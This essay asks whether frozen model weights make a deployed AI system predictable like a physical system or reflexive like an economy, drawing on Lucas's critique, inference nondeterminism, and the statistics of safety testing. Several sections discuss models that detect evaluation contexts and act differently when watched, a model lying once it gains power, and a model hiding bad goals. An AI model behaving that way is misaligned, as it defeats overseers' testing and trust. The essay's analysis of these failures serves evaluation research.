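# Frozen network weights as fixed physical systems versus adaptive AI in deployment

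## What does it mean to compare a trained model to physics rather than to an economy?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts the text that follows its input. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic using stored numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and developers usually leave them unchanged afterward while people use the model.

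A trained model with frozen weights looks like a physical system, such as a pendulum or a planet, which scientists can measure today to predict its behaviour next year. An economy looks different because the people in it learn, partly from economists. Whether a trained model is more like a pendulum or an economy affects how much anyone can learn from a developer's pre-release tests about the model's behaviour after release.

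### How a model produces text

Training starts from random weights. The training program gives the network a passage, compares the network's prediction with the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the network further on narrower material, such as examples of helpful answers, and save the result. A saved version of the weights is called a snapshot, and its owner can copy, test and restore it exactly. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use.

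The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the context, which is all the text or other input available to it when it produces its next output. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 97 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The serving software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps. Because sampling is random, even a frozen model can answer the same question differently on different days.

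Most people use a network as part of a deployed system, which also includes instructions, memory, tools and serving software. The company that runs the system places instructions in the context ahead of the user's question, and a search tool adds web pages. Some systems also have a persistent memory, made up of notes they write in one session and read in later ones.

A little notation keeps these parts separate. Let θ be the weights and c the context. Then f(θ, c) is the probability distribution over possible outputs, and an output y is one draw from it:

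y ~ f(θ, c)

The probability of an output y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is the product p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × …, with the same θ in every factor and a context that grows by one token each time. When a session begins, the system copies some or all of its persistent memory, m, into c. The world (users, websites, other programs) supplies the rest of c. After the session, the system replaces m with an updated version, m′. Continual training, meaning any change developers make to the weights after release, replaces θ with θ′.

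A laboratory test and ordinary use differ in how many of these stay put.

| | Laboratory test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | Constant: one snapshot | Constant until the developer ships an update, then θ′ |
| Context c | The tester chooses it and can repeat it exactly | Differs with every user and grows during the session |
| Memory m | Usually empty, or reset before each run | Becomes m′ after each session, where the system keeps memory |
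| World | A set list of questions or a simulated environment | People and programs that respond to earlier outputs |

Testers have to hold the lower three rows fixed to compare one model with another. But only the top row looks much the same in both columns, and the inference from frozen weights to predictable behaviour depends on that row.

### Two casinos

Calling a system "like physics" means that the rule governing it does not change over time and does not depend on what anyone believes or publishes about it. Jupiter's orbit, for example, does not change when astronomers publish a table of it.

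*WARNING*, an essay by Lo and Mueller (2010) on economists' envy of physics, uses a block on a spring to show what such a rule lets a forecaster predict. The block's position at time t is x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ). With A = 2, ω = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the forecaster knows that the block will be at 1.7224 when t = 3.5. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 is added, the forecaster can no longer predict the position exactly but can still give a range, 1.4284 to 2.0164, that will contain it 95 per cent of the time. Even when the constants are unknown and the noise is far stronger than the signal, standard signal analysis recovers the frequency of a block that swings once an hour from 1,440 readings, taken once a minute for a day.

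Lo and Mueller compare the block with hidden constants to an honest casino that does not post its odds. A patient gambler can work out the odds because they never change. They compare financial markets to a casino that may or may not be honest and that changes its rules now and then without notice. Extra data helps much less there, because the rules may have changed since the data was collected.

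A frozen model resembles the honest casino in one respect, since θ is stored in a file and nobody has to estimate it from observations. Freezing the weights therefore removes one of the conditions that Lo and Mueller say can put a system in the other casino, parameters that vary too quickly to estimate. Their other conditions remain, namely nonlinearities too complex for existing methods, statistics that never settle down, and outcomes that depend on conditions the observer does not know. A network with billions of weights is highly nonlinear, the mix of contexts that users supply shifts from month to month, and a developer does not know in advance what any given user will type.

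### A relation that failed when governments used it

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, his critique of 1976, explained why an economy's rules might change in response to being used. Forecasters of the time described the economy with an equation of the form

s′ = F(s, x, b, ε)

Here s is the current state of the economy, s′ its state in the next period, x the policy (taxes, say, or the money supply), ε a random shock, and b a list of numbers that economists estimated from past data and then treated as constants. (Lucas wrote θ for b, but here θ stands only for weights.) To compare two policies, an economist put two sequences of x into the equation and looked at the results.

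Lucas objected that b summarises how households and firms make decisions, and that those decisions depend on the policy they expect. If λ is the rule that policy follows, then b is a function of λ, written b(λ). An economist who changes λ but holds b fixed is therefore simulating decisions that households and firms would not make under the new policy.

Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve, a relation in which more people had work when prices rose faster. In the late 1960s it was considered one of the more stable relations in economics, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1995) for his Nobel prize. It was tempting to conclude that accepting more inflation would bring more jobs.

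Lucas built a small model in which the curve is real and the offer is not. Each seller sees the price in his own market but cannot see the general price level. When his price goes up, he cannot tell whether customers want more of his product or whether all prices are rising, so he assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Averaged over all sellers,

output above trend = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

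Suppose sellers have long expected 2 per cent inflation. A statistician who plots output against inflation for those years will find an upward line with slope a. If the government relies on that line and raises inflation to 6 per cent permanently, output jumps for a while. Once sellers expect 6 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to trend with inflation four points higher. The slope also depends on policy, because when the general price level is more erratic, sellers more readily attribute a price rise to inflation and respond less.

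In the 1970s, governments and central banks in many countries let inflation soar for the sake of employment. Lars Svensson said in *Award ceremony speech*, when Lucas received the prize, that this brought no sustained gain in employment and that the Phillips curve shifted. Keynesian economists have questioned whether changed expectations explain that decade, so the episode is weaker evidence for Lucas's mechanism than the speech suggested. But the relation did fail while governments were relying on it.

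Ignoring expectations can cause large errors. Lucas reworked a well-regarded estimate of how much an investment tax credit stimulates spending on equipment. The estimate assumed that firms would think the credit was permanent. If firms instead expect it to last about a year and then vanish for about five, they hurry to invest while they can, and by his figures the stimulus from switching it on is about 4.5 times as large. He granted that the forecasting models worked well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence of how they would perform under a new policy.

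Economists and sociologists use the word "reflexivity" for the problem that undermined the Phillips curve. A system is reflexive if its behaviour changes because of predictions, tests or policies directed at it. A system can be hard to predict without being reflexive. Hurricanes are hard to predict, but forecasts don't change their course. A bank may be quite easy to predict, but it is reflexive because a newspaper's forecast of its failure can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

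A reflexive system can still follow laws. Lucas thought that economists have some hope of forecasting the response to a policy rule if the government announces it and sticks to it, because the public and the forecasters then expect the same policy. Saying that a system is like an economy is therefore a fairly narrow claim. It means that a regularity found under one regime may not survive a change of regime, and that observers can cause such a change by using the regularity.

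### The argument from frozen weights

The case for putting trained models with the pendulum has four premises, and a different question tests each of them.

1. The weights of a released model do not change while people use it. This depends on what happens when the weights keep changing after release.
2. So the model is one function, the same for every user on every day. This depends on whether a frozen model always gives the same answer and, for the deployed system, on what memory between sessions changes.
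3. The function does not react to being studied. This depends on what a frozen model can learn within one session, and on how the world's reaction to a model changes its behaviour.
4. So the regularities that testers find will persist in use. This depends on how much of a fixed function's behaviour anyone can predict, and on whether tests of one fixed version can cover a system that adapts.

No author seems to have set out all four together. The list combines points from several people, some of whom would reject the others' points.

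The first two premises come closest to Cal Newport's in *When it Comes to AI*. The biologist Bret Weinstein had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that a language model runs little experiments to discover what to say to make certain things happen. Newport replied that language models are static once trained, and that the same network generates every word of every ChatGPT response. He concluded that a deployed model cannot experiment, plan or learn.

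One of Newport's readers objected that software such as an AI-driven web browser puts the same token predictor inside a feedback loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again, and that this is more or less what Weinstein described. The reader has a point. Newport is right that the network is fixed, but his conclusion is about the deployed system, where only the weights θ are fixed. An experiment requires somewhere to record its result, and the context is enough for that.

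Testers rely every day on a weaker version of Premise 4, that an agent's behaviour under evaluation is informative evidence about its behaviour in deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) identifies this as a foundational and often unstated premise of current AI safety practice. Most testers would not claim that such evidence guarantees that regularities persist. But the evidence is only as good as the similarity between the two settings, and the paper warns that a capable model may detect the difference. If the context carries any reliable sign of a test, the model's output can depend on that sign.

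Premise 3 is true and nearly trivial as a claim about weights, because running a test on a frozen model does not alter θ, but it can be false as a claim about behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well when its context contains a contrived scenario about an invented company, and less well otherwise. The function f is the same in the test and in real use, but the tester has measured it at contexts that no customer will ever supply.

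*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this formally. If a model's behaviour depends on some variable that correlates with the testing regime, then the test data depend on the test protocol, and the test is no longer neutral. The paper also defines two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a set of tests if they predict the same distribution of results for everything the tests can observe. No decision rule that uses only those results can tell the two apart, though they may differ without limit outside the tests. These claims describe what testers could miss, and experiments are needed to learn how often actual models behave this way.

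A defender of the physics comparison can correctly answer that a model with a "test mode" and a "use mode" is still one function with the mode as part of its input. Lo and Mueller consider the same argument for markets. A process that switches between two sets of odds can in principle be redescribed as one larger model that never changes, but they say the usefulness of this redescription depends on how complex the larger model is. For a language model, the larger model is f(θ, c) itself. Premise 2 is still true, but it no longer helps a tester much.

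Similarly, the sellers in Lucas's example follow the same procedure before and after the policy, forming their best guess about prices and producing accordingly. Their tastes and technology need not change. The Phillips curve moves because expected inflation, the input to that procedure, has moved. So in an economy, as in a network, a fixed procedure can produce an unstable regularity.

### "Simulators" and the fixed rule

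"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, clearly separates an unchanging rule from the changing things it produces. Janus uses "GPT" to mean any transformer trained to predict the next token. The essay calls the trained network a simulator, a law that stays constant over time and determines how a text continues. It calls the characters, conversations and arguments that appear when someone runs the network simulacra, and these come and go. Janus thought that people who asked whether GPT is an agent, an oracle that answers questions, or a tool were confusing the simulator with its simulacra.

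The essay by janus compares GPT to the laws of physics. Two students sitting the same exam both obey those laws, and if one passes and the other fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course. In the same way, janus argued, a wrong answer from GPT is evidence about one configuration of text and rather little about the network. The essay supports this with results from GPT-3's first two years. Without any change to the weights, a prompt written as Python code raised the model's accuracy at sorting lists by 400 per cent, and reordering the worked examples in a prompt moved some benchmark scores by up to 30 per cent.

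One objection critics raise to the analogy is that networks do not work by simulating whatever produced their training text. Text on the internet sometimes contains a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a message and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the message itself. The person who wrote the passage had the message first, so retracing their steps does not help a network that has to predict the message from the hash. Defenders reply that janus's analogy never required networks to simulate the source of the text. On their reading, the state of the simulated world is the text so far, and the network supplies the rule that takes one state to the next.

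That reading is easier to defend, but it leaves little of the physics. A critic of the essay observed that it uses the word "physics" dozens of times and makes clear only in the first few that it is a metaphor. In mechanics, the present state of a system is enough to determine what follows, and the laws are short enough to print on a page. The state of a conversation, however, is its entire past, token by token, and the law is a table of probabilities with some high-level structure but no known compact form. The two are alike in that the rule does not change while the system runs.

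The physics metaphor also undercuts the argument from frozen weights. Physical laws never react to being studied, and economies run on them. A shopkeeper's atoms obeyed the same laws in 1965 and 1975, but the Phillips curve shifted because the shopkeeper's expectations about prices had changed. If a model is to its conversations as physics is to the world, then a constant θ no more guarantees stable behavior in conversations than constant physical laws guarantee a stable Phillips curve.

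Physicists have checked their laws far outside the conditions in which they first found them. Comparing a trained model to physics tends to assume, without similar evidence, that the model's rules also hold outside its training data. Near the end of the section on physics, Janus raised the problem that many different rules may predict GPT's training text equally well and still make different predictions about everything else.

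## Does a frozen model always give the same answer?

Premise 2 treats a frozen model as one function, the same for every user on every day. Freezing the weights does fix the function f(θ, c), but the random draw can still vary, and so can the hardware and software, which compute f only approximately.

### Sampling and temperature

The network's raw output is a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with the formula

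pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that sits outside the network. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 51. The weights and the scores are the same in every case. Since nobody can divide by zero, the software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time.

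Another way to control the draw is to fix the seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. With the same probabilities and the same seed, the software picks the same tokens. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft warns customers that answers can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration are the same.

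Developers have less control over sampling than they used to. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026 the company also dropped the temperature setting from its Python library, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. An outside tester therefore cannot switch off sampling on those models. Answers still vary even where a tester can switch it off.

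### Adding in a different order

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The exact sum of 1230, 4 and 4 is 1238. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds from left to right gets 1234, rounds it to 1230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

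Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

A common explanation for varying answers was that a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Horace He and his colleagues thought this was mostly wrong. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. They also pointed out that, when producing text, a language model normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

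The order does change with the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use a method that depends partly on the batch's size. In a large batch, there are enough sums to give every core its own. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum between cores and combines the partial totals at the end. On the three-digit machine, one core adding 1230, 4 and 4 in that order gets 1230. If one core holds the 1230 while another adds the two 4s, the total is 1240.

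The other users' text never enters the calculation. Only the grouping of the additions changes, and this usually doesn't affect the answer because the highest-scoring token stays the highest. However, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. The chosen token then becomes part of the context, so everything after it may be different.

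### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the answers kept diverging afterward.

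The team then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 elements evenly among four cores, while the new one always uses blocks of 256 and varies the number of blocks. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

The change made the server slower. The team tested it on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with one GPU and 1,000 short answers. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version 55, and a version with a better attention kernel 42. The team had not heavily optimised the code.

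Other engineers have since built on the result. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode, labeled beta, in a rival program. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it built batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, by its own assessment "with minimal performance overhead".

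Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a model down vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives SGLang's overhead as about 34 per cent. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested models spread over four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method, which keeps most of the server's fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which one it picks, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If that result holds up elsewhere, speed will no longer be much of a reason to accept varying answers.

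Xin and colleagues also give a useful formula for what an answer depends on. Leaving out a term specific to their method, and using the notation from the previous section, it is

y = F(c, s; θ, D; B)

where s is the seed, D the deployment (the chips, the serving software and their settings) and B the state of the batch. A server is batch-invariant if F gives the same y for every possible B. Holding D fixed matters as well. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips all stayed the same, though batch size could still alter them.

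Most people don't need identical text from run to run, but the answers themselves can also change. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a standard SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school-level maths problems in GSM8K, or 2.5 per cent. In an older study, Atil (2024) and twelve co-authors ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings meant to be deterministic, and saw accuracy vary by up to 15 per cent between runs. A swing that large could mislead someone comparing two models using a single run.

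### When the deployment changes

The batch, B, changes from second to second, and its effects are mostly small, but a change in D can last for weeks and do real damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such cases, which overlapped in August and September 2025 and which the company attributed solely to infrastructure bugs.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made these errors far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The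 routing was "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, while others noticed nothing.

The second bug was a faulty setting on some of the company's servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of their answers.

The third involved the fast approximate method Anthropic used to narrow the choice to the most likely tokens before drawing one. Because of a compiler bug, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August, because they thought they had fixed the underlying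 problem.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and that the company's evaluations were noisy. It promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use. The episode makes Premise 2 harder to rely on, because for several weeks the answers depended on which server a user reached, even though the company had not retrained anything.

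A company can also change a model's answers deliberately by rewriting the instructions it puts ahead of every question. This changes c for all its users at once but leaves θ the same, and the company may not tell anyone. OpenAI's seed feature came with a partial remedy called the system fingerprint. This code, included in each response, identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced the answer, and it changes when OpenAI alters them.

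One product name can also cover several sets of weights. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that safety classifiers may decline a request, for instance one about biology, and that developers can have another model try it instead. An application built on Opus 5.5 may then answer most questions with one network and a few sensitive ones with another. Someone testing how the application handles dangerous biology could end up measuring the substitute model, which is a valid test of the application but not of Opus 5.5.

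Developers can avoid some of these surprises by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot by name. But this fixes only θ, so it would not have prevented the faults of 2025, which were all in D.

### What remains predictable

Premise 2 is true of the function but not of the deployed system. This matters less to the comparison with physics than it may seem, because neither rounding noise nor a change of version resembles what happened to the Phillips curve, which moved because people had come to expect the policy. Rounding varies with traffic, not with what anyone has concluded about the model. A tester who sends a thousand requests at once does change the batch, and therefore what she is measuring, but the effect is unrelated to what she is testing for, and batch-invariant kernels remove it. A company may change versions in response to test results or complaints, but then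 the company has reacted, not the model, and the old weights are still on file.

What a frozen model offers is a fixed probability law, and such a law says little about the next answer and a good deal about the next thousand. Suppose a model answers some question correctly 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 fresh attempts the expected number of correct answers is 900, with a standard deviation of

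√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5

so the count will fall between about 881 and 919 in 95 per cent of such trials. This is the honest casino again. It also gives testers a way of noticing that something has changed. If the model gets 900 right in July and 850 in September, chance is a very poor explanation.

Small faults are much harder to catch this way. If all of the 0.8 per cent of requests that Anthropic misrouted in early August had produced wrong answers, a 90 per cent success rate would have fallen to about 89.3 per cent. A tester would need roughly 30,000 attempts before the fault began and as many after to distinguish that drop from chance with reasonable confidence (three standard deviations). Most misrouted requests probably did not fail outright, so the number of attempts needed would be higher.

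Rare behaviour raises the same difficulty. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. Over a million customer requests, it will happen about 100 times. The tester will most likely miss the behaviour even though the model's output probabilities are the same in testing and in use.

Some evidence suggests that measured quantities hold steady even on commercial models whose sampling users cannot turn off. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) estimated a boundary marking each model's capacity on a task and repeated the measurement five times. For nine models without a temperature setting, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 6 per cent of the capacity, while capacities differed between models by a factor of about a hundred. Gemini 3.7 Flash varied more in a separate set of five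 scans, with boundaries from 290 to 394. Still, five runs were enough to tell most of these models apart.

The law can also include the rounding noise at temperature zero. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* treats this noise as though the model were sampling at a small temperature above zero, and proposes a way to estimate that temperature from outputs. The estimate depends on the server environment as well as the model, so it could go out of date when the provider changes its hardware.

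All these calculations apply to one context or one fixed set of contexts. A model that gets a question right 90 per cent of the time may do much worse when somebody rewords it, and the 1,000 attempts at the original wording don't show how much worse.

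## How much of a fixed function's behaviour can be predicted?

To find out how rewording a question affects a model's answers, a tester can put the new wording to the same snapshot and tally the answers again. Economists cannot run a comparable test, because nobody can rerun the 1970s with steadier prices to see how unemployment would have differed.

### What a snapshot allows

The strongest reason to treat a frozen model like a physical system is that testers can run controlled experiments on it. Suppose a bank wants a model to sort loan applications and worries that applicants' names affect the result. A tester can copy the snapshot onto 100 machines, give every copy the same application with only the name changed, and run each version 1,000 times. Every run starts from the same context, so earlier applications can't influence later ones, whereas a human loan officer would notice the repetition.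 If approvals differ by more than chance would explain, the name is the cause, because nothing else changed.

A frozen network is in some ways easier to study than a planet. Testers can rerun it from the same starting point or change its input and see what happens, whereas astronomers cannot put Jupiter back where it was last year or nudge it. Testers who have the weights can also read every number the network computes on the way to an answer. By changing one of those numbers and rerunning the rest of the network, they can find out whether the answer depends on it.

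A person can see every number in a network without understanding how it works. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that developers should make research into how networks work internally a first-class objective, but it also notes that the methods are hard to scale up, their findings are uncertain, and the concepts inside a network may not match the ones people use.

A tester can easily find out how a snapshot behaves in a context that is already written down by running it, so the difficulty is in predicting its behaviour in contexts nobody has run.

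### Too many prompts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and every prompt is 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible prompts is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5000

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1000 prompts would remain.

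Testers therefore see a tiny sample of the function and have to infer the rest. For an arbitrary function, they can infer nothing. A toy model with only eight possible prompts, each of which gets either a safe or an unsafe answer, could be any of 2^8 = 256 functions. If a tester tries seven prompts and gets seven safe answers, that rules out 254 of them. Of the two that remain, one is safe on the eighth prompt and the other is not, so the tester has learned nothing about the eighth answer. The same holds for any number of prompts.

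A neural network design can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. At 16 bits per weight, a network the size of GPT-3 takes up 2.8 trillion bits, so there can be at most 2^(2.8 trillion) different networks of that design. But there are 2^(10^5000) ways to label every prompt "safe" or "unsafe". Almost none of these labelings corresponds to any setting of the weights, so a network's answers to different prompts must be related in some way.

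A million test results, each giving at most one bit of information, could still leave an enormous number of possible networks that agree on every test and disagree elsewhere. To predict untested behaviour, a tester has to assume something about how the trained network generalises, for instance that prompts which look alike to people will get similar answers. That assumption holds often enough to make language models useful for new questions, but it also fails in ways that are hard to guess. GPT-3, for example, was sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Statistical learning theory gives guarantees about new inputs, but they usually cover only inputs from the same source as the old ones, and for large networks they tend to be too loose to use.

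### Can tests rule out a hidden exception?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks safety testing cannot work for this reason. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, he compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both. He argues that there are always infinitely many such alternatives, so neither tests nor research into a network's internals can show that a model is safe. He concludes that people can keep AI in line only the way they keep each other in line, through policing, deterrence and social practices.

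Arvan's premise is right, and the toy model with eight prompts illustrates it on a small scale. But his argument seems to count against any prediction based on past observations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds in the middle of the twentieth century. Every green emerald observed so far also fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards, yet people still expect emeralds to stay green. Arvan's remedy faces the same doubt, because deterrence works only if people keep responding to punishment as they have in the past.

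One reply to Arvan is that guarantees are the wrong standard. Outside fundamental physics, scientists rely on coarse regularities that summarise a system without tracking all its parts, and these extend to new conditions with varying success. Chemists predict the reactions of new compounds fairly well, while ecologists are much worse at predicting how a species will do in a new habitat. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are reproducible, as in chemistry, so it is hard to say in advance which of the two they will resemble more. Even *The limited upside of interpretability*, a sceptical essay about research into networks' internals, accepts that coarse models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in unfamiliar conditions, though only of limited scope.

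Freezing the weights also weakens Arvan's example somewhat. A frozen network can respond to a date only if the context contains the date or some clue to it, so a function that changes "after 1 January" really changes when the context indicates that 1 January has passed. A tester can check for this by entering a later date. Arvan's argument is stronger for a function that changes once the model has gained power over humanity, because testers can only simulate that condition, and it is harder to simulate convincingly than a date.

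The main disagreement is over how likely training is to produce functions that behave one way under test and another way in use. Emeralds have no reason to turn blue, but Arvan thinks a capable model with bad goals would have a reason to hide those goals, since that is the best strategy for achieving them. If training does tend to produce such functions, the comparison with emeralds is much less comforting.

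### Proofs about networks

For some networks, mathematicians can prove without sampling that a property holds for every input in some range. Frozen weights make such a proof useful, because it remains valid as long as nobody changes them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum, then returns it if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the tester knows which of these two cases applies to every unit, the network reduces to linear algebra. But n units have 2^n combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

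The paper proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method of finding one or ruling it out can take exponentially longer as the network grows. This is the worst case, and actual networks may be easier to check. The paper also adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, so that some units can temporarily violate the ReLU rule and be corrected later. The adapted method splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, which in the experiments was much less often than the worst case suggests.

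*Reluplex* (2017) presents a method for proving how a network will behave and applies it to 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 or 20. The paper proves, for instance, that the networks will always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and will never report it if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

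Language models are vastly larger, but a worse problem may be that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and no such statement exists for most of what people worry about in language models. A computer can work with an inequality such as "the other aircraft is more than so many feet away", but nobody knows how to write "the answer would help someone build a weapon" as inequalities over tokens.

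A more sweeping argument from the theory of computation seems to imply that nobody can predict a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Theorists have shown that idealised transformers are Turing-complete, so with suitable weights they can carry out any computation that any computer can. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and much the same is true of almost any other question about what programs eventually do.

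Proofs that no general method can tell whether a fixed network will ever stop don't apply to real models, because they assume unlimited numerical precision or unlimited working space. A real model stores its numbers in a few bits and has a finite context. Suppose the context holds 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000, the oldest tokens drop out as new ones arrive, and the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The model then has at most about 10^5000 possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat. A computer with enough time could determine which.

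Turing-completeness also concerns what some weights could do, so it implies little about any particular θ. For example, a transformer whose weights are all zero is easy to predict.

A more practical limit on prediction remains. If a user asks a model to work through a long calculation, there may be no quicker way to learn the result than to do the calculation. A deployed system that can write files also has storage outside its context, which makes it closer to the idealised machine than the network alone is.

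### Three thousand clean tests

Without proofs, testers fall back on statistics. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 0.001, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. (The handy rule is 3 divided by the number of tests.)

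If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, at the same confidence, the tester would need 30 million tests without a failure. These calculations hold only if the tests are a random sample of the uses. If customers ask different things, or ask them differently, the 3,000 tests put no limit on the failure rate that customers will see.

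Each test gives more information if it measures the chance of a harmful answer instead of only counting refusals. A refusal counts as a success whether that chance was one in ten or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance, the "elicitation probability", for each query. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, wanted to use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst ones would be in a much larger deployment.

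They relied on a regularity in the extremes. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, which is a factor of 1.5. The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about −2.67, a chance of one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of one in 60. Written as a formula, the score

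ψ = −log(−log p)

rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The main experiments used generated queries that asked Claude models from 2024 for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The experiments then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. The average miss was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The large misses mostly involved very small probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was under 0.02.

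These results are useful to a developer who wants an early warning, but they depend on the assumption that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The paper states this assumption but does not test it, and notes that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Its largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day.

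### Replaying old conversations

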